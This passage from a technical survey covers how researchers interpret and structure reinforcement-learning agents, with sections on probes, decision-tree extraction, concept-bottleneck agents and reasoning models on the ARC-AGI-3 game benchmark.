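Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Searching for attacks can therefore prove that an agent has a weakness, but not that it has none.

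### Reading activations with linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to look inside the network, which tests of behaviour treat as a closed box. Researchers run the trained agent, record the activations in some layer, and label each situation with a fact, such as whether the player's king is safe. They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the sum also predicts the label in new situations, the network holds the information in a form that is easy to extract. Because a probe combines many units, it can find knowledge that no single unit represents. The sum that detects the ladder in the two-unit example is a linear probe.

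McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for a wide range of human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They found many of them, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They could also trace when each one appeared during training and in which layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They extracted candidates from the network, kept those that seemed both new and teachable, and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and afterwards did better on others. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people can be taught at least some of what a network learns for itself, though these were elite players and they learned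 from examples, not written rules.

A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information it finds. Suppose one unit in a network records the height of Pong's ball and another the height of the opponent's paddle, and the network chooses its move by

0 × ball unit + 1 × paddle unit

A probe will recover the ball's height perfectly from the first unit, although that unit has no effect on the move. Because the ball's and paddle's heights usually match, a probe could also predict the ball's height fairly well from the paddle unit alone.

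To find out what the agent uses, researchers have to change its activations while it is playing and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In this network, changing the value of the paddle unit would alter the agent's move, but changing the ball unit would not.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined probes with interventions to test whether an agent was planning. The agent, DRC, trained for 250 million steps on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It is model-free because its designers gave it no world model or search, but earlier researchers had noticed that it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move.

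DRC's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board, and updates them three times per move. Bush and colleagues guessed that, if the agent planned, these numbers would encode two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, namely up, down, left, right and never. For each value k, the probe calculates

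lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 activations for the square and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest sum is the probe's answer.

Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to have learned to solve Sokoban by itself. Bush and colleagues checked this by training similar probes on the board instead of the activations, and those did far worse. Accuracy would have been a misleading score because the agent never touches most squares. If 90% of the labels were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate. The researchers instead used the macro F1 score, which gives all five values equal weight and would give that probe only 0.19 out of 1.

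When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed course after running into an obstacle. When they made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the decoded routes predicted its later actions better.

For the intervention, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

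g → g + wₖ

An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers added random lists of numbers of similar size.

| What the intervention redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
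| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between trials, so a success rate of 56% means much less than it would seem to without this comparison. The results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the decoded plans influence the agent's actions. "Model-free" thus describes what the designers built, and a network without a built-in planner can still learn to plan.

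This agent was unusually easy to inspect. Its network's activations are arranged in the same grid as the board, so the team knew where to look for facts about each square, and it is easy to guess what a plan in Sokoban would contain. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their probes show roughly where the agent plans to go, which is a useful kind of decomposability, but they do not provide rules from which a person could calculate its next move.

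### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Saliency maps are easier to produce than probes because nobody has to choose a concept first, but they are also easy to over-interpret. Blüml and colleagues point out that in Pong the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer may think the agent is following the ball when it is relying on the opponent's paddle.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain Atari agents. Many of the explanations were subjective and, as stated, could not be proved wrong. Atrey and colleagues turned some of them into predictions about what should happen if an object moved or disappeared, then made that change in the game. The maps often did not support the explanation. As the paper's title suggests, saliency maps are better for finding ideas to test than for establishing why an agent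 acted.

Probes and more elaborate methods can mislead too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

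Researchers have obtained explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, that are as convincing as those of trained networks. Méloux and colleagues list saliency methods, probes and even some causal analyses among the techniques affected. A random network scrambles its input but does not destroy all the information in it, so a probe may still recover the ball's position. Comparing the trained agent with an untrained copy would expose the mistake of attributing that information to training. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

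### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. Researchers who study language models have recently tried to remove this limit by translating activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model for this purpose. The first turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the second tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the error

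‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the line. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

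The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. But the team could measure these error rates only for claims about the text the model had read, because claims about what the model intends cannot be checked in the same way.

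The method does not transfer directly to a network that plays Atari. The method's translator starts as a copy of the model under study, which can already generate text, but a game-playing network cannot.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and explain completely how these produce behaviour, but it now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write.

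Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Translating activations into descriptions has already helped people investigate unwanted behaviour. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data. But they advise scepticism about individual claims in the descriptions, and used other methods to check the ideas the descriptions suggested.

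## Whether explicit structure makes an agent understandable, and at what cost

If people could read an agent's policy directly, they would have less need to probe its network's activations. Researchers get readable policies either by translating a trained network into rules or by making the agent act through named parts from the start. Both approaches have produced agents that play well, but people cannot always understand a policy that they can read.

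### Copying a network into a decision tree

In policy extraction, a simple policy learns to imitate a neural one. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It produces a decision tree, which chooses an action through a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a ball is above a certain height.

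A neural network, the teacher, first learns the task in the usual way. VIPER records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes, and fits a decision tree to them. Next, the tree plays, and VIPER records what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the data, fits a new tree and repeats. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states the teacher never reaches, so the teacher's own games contain no examples of how to recover.

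VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and the second term is the expected return after the worst action there. Suppose the ball in Pong has just left the player's paddle, and the three possible moves are worth 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, which gives a weight of 0.02. When the ball is about to arrive, the moves might be worth 0.60, −0.20 and −0.90, which gives a weight of 1.5. VIPER uses the second state 75 times as often as the first when it fits the tree.

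With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes (tests and final actions) scored a perfect 21 in Atari Pong, as did its teacher, a DQN. A tree trained without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

How often a tree agrees with its teacher can be a misleading measure of how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy agrees with the teacher in all but one state and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found a milder case in LunarLander, a simulated Moon landing. A tree matched its teacher's action in 78% of states and earned 46% of the teacher's return, while a set of weighted sums matched it in 73% and earned 198%.

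Extracting a tree from a trained teacher saves no experience, because the teacher still needs all its usual practice and extraction can add more. For Pong, VIPER collected 10 more stretches of play in each of 80 rounds. Training a tree directly from reward, without a teacher, can take even more experience. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with an earlier method of this kind on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. After 200,000 attempts, the earlier method had reached 104 points out of 200. VIPER's trees reached 200, and the comparison included the teacher's attempts.

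### What a formal check can find

VIPER produces decision trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides all possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. If the physics of the task is simple enough, a program called a solver can check every state in a region at once.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong with no opponent, where the player only has to keep the ball from falling past a paddle at the bottom. A 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers traced the fault to a group of states where the tree chose a bad action, and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, as long as the ball starts in the upper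 half of the screen and its vertical speed is not too low.

The original network did not make this mistake, so the translation introduced it. The network may have other faults, but the researchers had no way to find out. They also could not prove that the Atari Pong tree never loses, because they had no equations for that game.

A solver can check a tree that is too large for a person to understand as a whole. A reader of the 769-node tree can find the action for one state by following a single path of at most 16 tests, but would have to consider all 385 paths to know in general when the paddle will move up. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to reach 96% of the network's return. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* calls VIPER's trees explainable, since one can always list the tests that led to an action, but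 says that deep ones are not simulatable.

### Programs that fill in a template

A program can do arithmetic and remember earlier observations, so it may need far fewer lines than a decision tree needs nodes. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that could drive a simulated racing car. A small change to a program can change its reward abruptly, which makes a search guided by reward alone unreliable, so they searched for programs that imitated a neural network already trained to drive.

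One of the resulting programs controls acceleration and uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The program then calculates

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

where an error is the target minus the engine speed at that moment. Suppose the car is in the middle and the last five engine speeds were 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. The three terms are about 0.08, 0.002 and −0.49, so the result is −0.41. The program eases off even though the engine is below its target, because the engine speed is rising quickly. Anyone with a calculator can work this out, so the policy is simulatable, although nothing in it explains why the target should be 0.44.

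The formula follows a standard template from control engineering, which Verma and colleagues supplied. The search filled in the numbers and the condition for switching between targets. The programs performed worse than the neural driver, but they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred more easily to new tracks. The template probably helped with all of this, since it rules out erratic driving that a network could learn.

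Some later methods learn programs without a neural teacher. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, one such method from 2022 needs carefully designed low-level actions. Code to Control has no neural teacher that has practised the game, but it relies on a language model's background knowledge. Both methods get part of the policy from something other than practice in the task.

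### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that must choose actions using only named quantities, a constraint known as a concept bottleneck. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. The second uses a fixed set of formulas to calculate relations between objects, such as vertical distance. The third chooses an action from these quantities. PPO trains this last stage as a small network, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree.

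Trees depend heavily on the second stage. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks did significantly worse in only one. A network can subtract one height from another, but an ordinary tree can only compare one variable at a time with a fixed number. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at 16 heights. A tree that receives the vertical distance between them needs one test to determine whether the ball is above the paddle, but a tree that receives only the two heights needs at least 30.

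After the same 20 million frames of training per game, SCoBots scored about as well as or better than deep agents that played from images. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

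To test this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. SCoBots and deep agents that had trained on ordinary Pong both fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects. Agents that trained without it could play whether or not the opponent was visible, by returning steep shots that it found hard to reach. (The tree that VIPER extracted in 2018 could not have used the shortcut, since its inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle.)

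The readable agent learned the same shortcut as the deep ones, so the named quantities did not prevent the fault. They did make it visible, and they made correcting it as simple as deleting an entry from a list. However, the agent's own designers found and corrected the fault, and the correction depended on their knowing that a good player should watch the ball. The experiment does not show how easily anyone else could have done the same.

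SCoBots also allowed the researchers to correct a badly chosen reward. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Deep agents and uncorrected SCoBots scored well without completing the level. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, SCoBots completed it. Named objects made this reward easy to write, but the deep agents did not receive it and might have improved just as much if they had.

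### What "left of" refers to

SCoBots uses a hand-written formula for every relation, but the useful meaning of a phrase such as "left of" can change between games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only on the ladder's platform. In Skiing, the player has to know which side of a flag they are on before they reach it. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an agent learn what its named relations mean.

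The agent uses rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder". For each relation, such as "left of", a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. The network learns partly from the game's reward and partly from a penalty for departing from a generic definition of the relation, which a language model wrote as code. The penalty can fade as training goes on.

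In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents that used the generic definitions unchanged scored 910 or 1,112, depending on the language model. An agent that learned the relations from reward alone scored 1,280. Agents that combined the generic definitions with learning from reward scored 3,625 or 3,540, close to the 3,683 scored with expert-written definitions.

Some of the learned relations still had the wrong meaning. "Left of ladder" could be true of a player near a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earns a large reward. Such errors are likely because, given the rule above, training pushes "left of ladder" to become true wherever going right is rewarded, even with no ladder nearby. A person who read the rule would then have a clear but false idea of why the agent moved. Shindo and colleagues found these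 errors by mapping each relation's truth value across the screen, so the named parts of a structured agent may need the same kind of inspection as a network.

In the full games, a neural policy shares control with the rules and takes over when, for example, a monkey is close. The agent with learned relations earned the highest return in Kangaroo, but it reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, where the player has to rescue divers, the agent with expert definitions earned the highest return, but only agents with learned relations ever rescued all six divers. Training took 10 million steps in the simplified games and 60 million in the full ones, more than DQN used.

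Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *SDRL* that their agent was both more interpretable and more data-efficient than earlier deep agents. A planner chooses subtasks, such as fetching a key, and the agent learns to carry out each one through deep reinforcement learning. Both benefits come from rules about the task that human experts wrote in advance. The agent also needs a ready-made module to recognise objects. A person can read which subtask the agent has chosen, but neural networks still control the individual movements.

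### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her argument applies mainly to data whose variables already have a meaning, such as medical records. For such data, many models often predict about equally well, and the more good models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. Rudin thinks people who make high-stakes decisions should look for a simple model before they settle for an opaque one. She adds that an explanation of an opaque model added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. People can also find mistakes more easily in a simple model, so it may end up more accurate.

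In 2022, Rudin, Yishay Mansour and Michal Moshkovitz extended the argument to reinforcement learning by proving that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) questions whether this result is conclusive. The trees in the proof are oblique, meaning each test can compare a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, and nobody had shown that people can understand such trees. The proof also doesn't establish how much experience an agent would need to find a good tree.

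Kohler and colleagues then trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games with object positions as input. The policies were ordinary trees, oblique trees, weighted sums or very small networks. No type was best on every task. In Pong, a tree offered the best combination of score and readability, and the policies that were hardest to read did not solve the game. In LunarLander, a small network offered the best combination. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong, none of the small policies reached the target score.

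Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found similar variation between tasks. They copied trained networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
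| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little or no return in the first two tasks and about half in the last two. In LunarLander, the tree did better than the network it copied, perhaps because the network had overfit. These results support Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, but they also show that the trade-off can be severe. It may still be avoidable in the walking and running tasks, since a larger tree or one trained differently might do better.

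Ringer and Tokic also tried to make the trees smaller. One of their methods removes the branches the policy uses least, then reruns the policy to measure how much return it has lost. The rerun is necessary because some rarely used branches are crucial. In a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the full tree kept 90% of the network's return, and one with 32 leaves kept 78%. A tree with 116 leaves kept 52%, but returns varied so much between episodes that such differences are uncertain.

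### Measuring readability with and without readers

Kohler and colleagues measured interpretability without human readers. They rewrote each policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time, then measured how long a computer took to choose an action and how many bytes the code took up. The time stands in for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees chose actions quickly because each action uses only one path through the tree, but a small network could take up less space than a tree.

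These measures agree with some earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. But a processor can multiply two decimals almost as fast as it can compare them, while a person takes much longer to multiply them. The measures also don't account for meaning. Renaming "ball_height" to "x7" throughout a policy would shorten the code and so make it appear more interpretable.

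Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their measure and say they still need user studies to validate it. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents readable programs for scheduling jobs, also defers such studies to future work. One of its rules adds and subtracts five weighted quantities to decide whether to put the jobs with the most remaining work first. A reader can see which quantities favor each choice, but would need a calculator to predict the decision.

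Qian and colleagues did test people, asking 50 participants to work out which action a decision tree would choose in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree matched the neural policy's return almost exactly, but its inputs were 16 unnamed numbers that a network had computed from the screen. One path leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow these steps without learning whether a ghost was nearby. When the researchers had a language model explain the path in plain English, it only restated the thresholds.

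The study is only weak evidence that people can even follow the tree. Its four questions gave values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree it showed begins by testing feature 13. That tree was also shortened to three levels of tests, whereas the full tree was the one that matched the network's return.

In LunarLander, the same method produced trees that are easier to understand, because the inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine if the lander's downward speed is above one threshold and its rotation is below another. This path is as deep as the one in the Ms. Pac-Man example, so the difference comes entirely from the inputs.

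A language model's explanation can also make a policy seem better than it is. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may rely on prior knowledge of a game instead of describing the policy accurately. For example, an explanation of the Pong tree that followed the opponent might well have said that the tree followed the ball.

### Readable parts in agents that are hard to predict

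PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, so reading it at ten lines a minute would take almost seven hours. Each of its rules is short and has a clear subject, which makes the program decomposable. But because PoE-World weighs its rules against one another, someone who has read only the rule for jumping can't be sure the player will rise.

Many structured agents also rely on an object detector that may itself be a neural network. If the detector mistakes a skull for a key, the rule "go to the key" will send the player to the skull, and reading the rule will not reveal the problem. A person who wants to know why an agent made a particular move may therefore have to check the detector as well as the rules. Delfosse and colleagues tested how well SCoBots that kept their neural action selector could learn with a faulty detector, which missed 5% of objects and shifted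 the positions of others by a few pixels. These errors noticeably lowered the agents' scores only in Kangaroo.

When an agent plans, even a short and accurate world model may not reveal what the agent will do. The rules of chess are easy to learn, but they are not enough to predict AlphaZero's next move, which also depends on its search and its network. WorldCoder and EMPA have readable world models but share this limitation to a lesser degree. By contrast, the next move of the Pong program from Code to Control is easy to calculate, but a reader could not learn from the program that the ball bounces off walls.

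## Reasoning models that learn new games in few actions

A reasoning model can combine learned weights with explicit structure. It stores its knowledge in network weights, as DQN does, but it can also write down rules for an unfamiliar game while playing it. It can make up its own notation for these rules, whereas EMPA could state rules only in a language that people had built for it. By late 2026, the best of these models could learn small new games in fewer actions than people need.

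### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine intelligence, introduced a set of 135 such games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, select a cell or undo the last move. The player is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model's prompt says only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn.

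The designers tried to rely only on knowledge that every player would have, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and avoided similarities with existing games.

The score measures sample efficiency directly. For each completed level, an agent earns

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the human reference. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. Exploration counts, because every action does, but reasoning and running one's own programs are free.

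The human reference is demanding because it is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). In one game, only 2 of 14 people finished. At least two people solved each game, but a score of 100% means completing every level of every game at about the median pace, which a typical member of the public would not manage.

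### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at human speed, would have scored 4.8%, so these models must have completed hardly any levels or completed them very slowly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what an action did but failed to turn it into a useful rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it should aim the container before pouring. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

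A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions with the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation keeps these games unpublished and uses them to test commercial models. At its highest reasoning setting, where it scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

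ARC Prize's *Results* shows that other leading models had caught up by November. GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Smaller models remained far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, even though it solved 81.7% of the static puzzles in the previous test, ARC-AGI-2.

Astra used few actions, but its computation was expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The games are also simpler than most real tasks because their rules involve no chance, their goals are fixed, and nothing happens until the player moves. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports Julian Togelius's finding that people learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model. Astra's result overturns this finding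 for ARC-AGI-3, but does not show how Astra would perform in a fast game that doesn't wait for the player to think.

### Rules and solvers written during play

Astra kept notes as it played, many in a compact notation of its own. In a game with sliding and rotating mechanisms, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the note lists, in order, the lengths Astra planned to set them to. Other notes recorded where the controls were, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July. The Decoder reports that it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

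When ARC Prize tested Astra with a setup that let it run code, Astra also wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra thus built a world model, a planner and a check against experience, which are much the same parts that WorldCoder and PoE-World have by design.

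These notes and programs make part of the agent decomposable. A person who knows which mechanism is colour 8 can read the plan and notice if the order is wrong. The agent as a whole is not simulatable, because a network still determines what the agent writes and when it follows or abandons a plan.

### People, reasoning models and older agents on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 compares reasoning models with people but not with agents designed specifically to learn games. Botos and colleagues compared all three on games written in the Video Game Description Language, which EMPA also uses to represent rules. Thirty-two people played while in a brain scanner. Each of two groups played six games, but five were the same for both, so the study's reported total of twelve games includes only seven different ones. Each game had nine levels, and later levels introduced new objects or rules.

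The researchers tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. None of them trained on the games during the study. At each step, a model received a text listing the colour and position of each object, the score and the player's inventory. It could also read the full history so far, including its own earlier reasoning. In the main tests, the models also received a general description of grid games and hints about discovering rules, but not the rules themselves.

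To compare learning speeds, Botos and colleagues counted the steps before the first win on each level. They then measured how far each agent's distribution of step counts was from the human one on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the distributions are identical. If the logarithms are natural, which fits the published step counts, an agent that always took about 22 times as many steps as people would have a distance of 3.07. A distance of 0.28 corresponds to a factor of about 1.3.

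| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Levels solved | Median steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | – | 40 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro had the smallest distance, 0.28, and all the reasoning models except DeepSeek V4-Flash were closer to people than EMPA was. The distance covers only levels that an agent won, so an agent that solves few levels can still have a small distance. V4-Flash had the least human-like discovery times of the eight but solved 59% of levels, the second-highest share, while V4-Pro was not among the top three. The reasoning model that solved the most levels, DeepSeek V3.2, only matched EMPA, and both were about ten percentage points behind people.

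The models received text, so they did not have to find objects in an image. This does not explain their lead over Double DQN and EfficientZero V2, because those agents received a separate grid for each kind of object and did not have to find them either. In its earlier comparison with EMPA, Double DQN had learned from images. Botos and colleagues also tuned both neural agents separately for each game, but the agents still needed far more experience than people.

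The reasoning models were slower than people at winning a level they had already won. They often replayed their first winning route move by move, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. This problem was milder in larger Qwen models and nearly absent in the DeepSeek models. On levels where other characters moved at random, the smaller models also failed to adjust to the characters' new positions. EMPA and EfficientZero V2 had no comparable difficulty.

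In one record, DeepSeek V3.2 worked out the rules of a game based on Zelda. It had not yet identified which object it controlled, so it chose "up", saw that the dark blue object had moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and concluded that this was the player. After its first win, it inferred that the goal was to carry the orange object to the green one. This resembles EMPA's planned experiments, although nobody had written a procedure telling the model to experiment.

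### Where the structure came from

Someone who agrees with Sutton can argue that experience produced the structure. OpenAI did not need to give Astra a list of possible object types or a planner based on contact, because the model learned to build such things from enormous amounts of training data. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, which adds no strategy for the games, scores were 0.5% or less in March and up to 62.7% in September.

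Sergey Rodionov's experiments also favour this view. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that used GPT-5.5 to write a Python model of each game, check it against all observations so far, simplify it and plan with it. The agent scored 58.1% on the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then tested which of these parts mattered. One version only had to keep a description of the game in words. The others added, in turn, a persistent program, requests to simplify it, and exact checks against the recorded play.

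With GPT-5.5 at the higher of two effort settings, the version that described games in words scored 72.5%. Requiring a program lowered this to 69.7%, adding simplification gave 73.1%, and adding the checks gave 74.8%. The last version used more than three times as many tokens as the first, after weighting them by price. Each version played each game once, so small differences may be luck. The choice of model and effort had a larger effect, with the average score over the four versions rising from 34% with GPT-5.4 at lower effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at higher effort. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, the version that described games in words completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human reference.

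Every version could write and run short programs at any time, so this shows that a capable model gains little from being told to maintain one particular kind of structure, not that code is unnecessary. Tufa Labs reached a similar conclusion with a much smaller open model, which won a competition prize in mid-2026 by playing through short Python programs. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when left to improvise.

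The opposite interpretation is that the models succeed because they use explicit structure during play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this method and 13.3% without it. The weights were identical, so additional training cannot explain the difference. The gain is slightly inflated because the team reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

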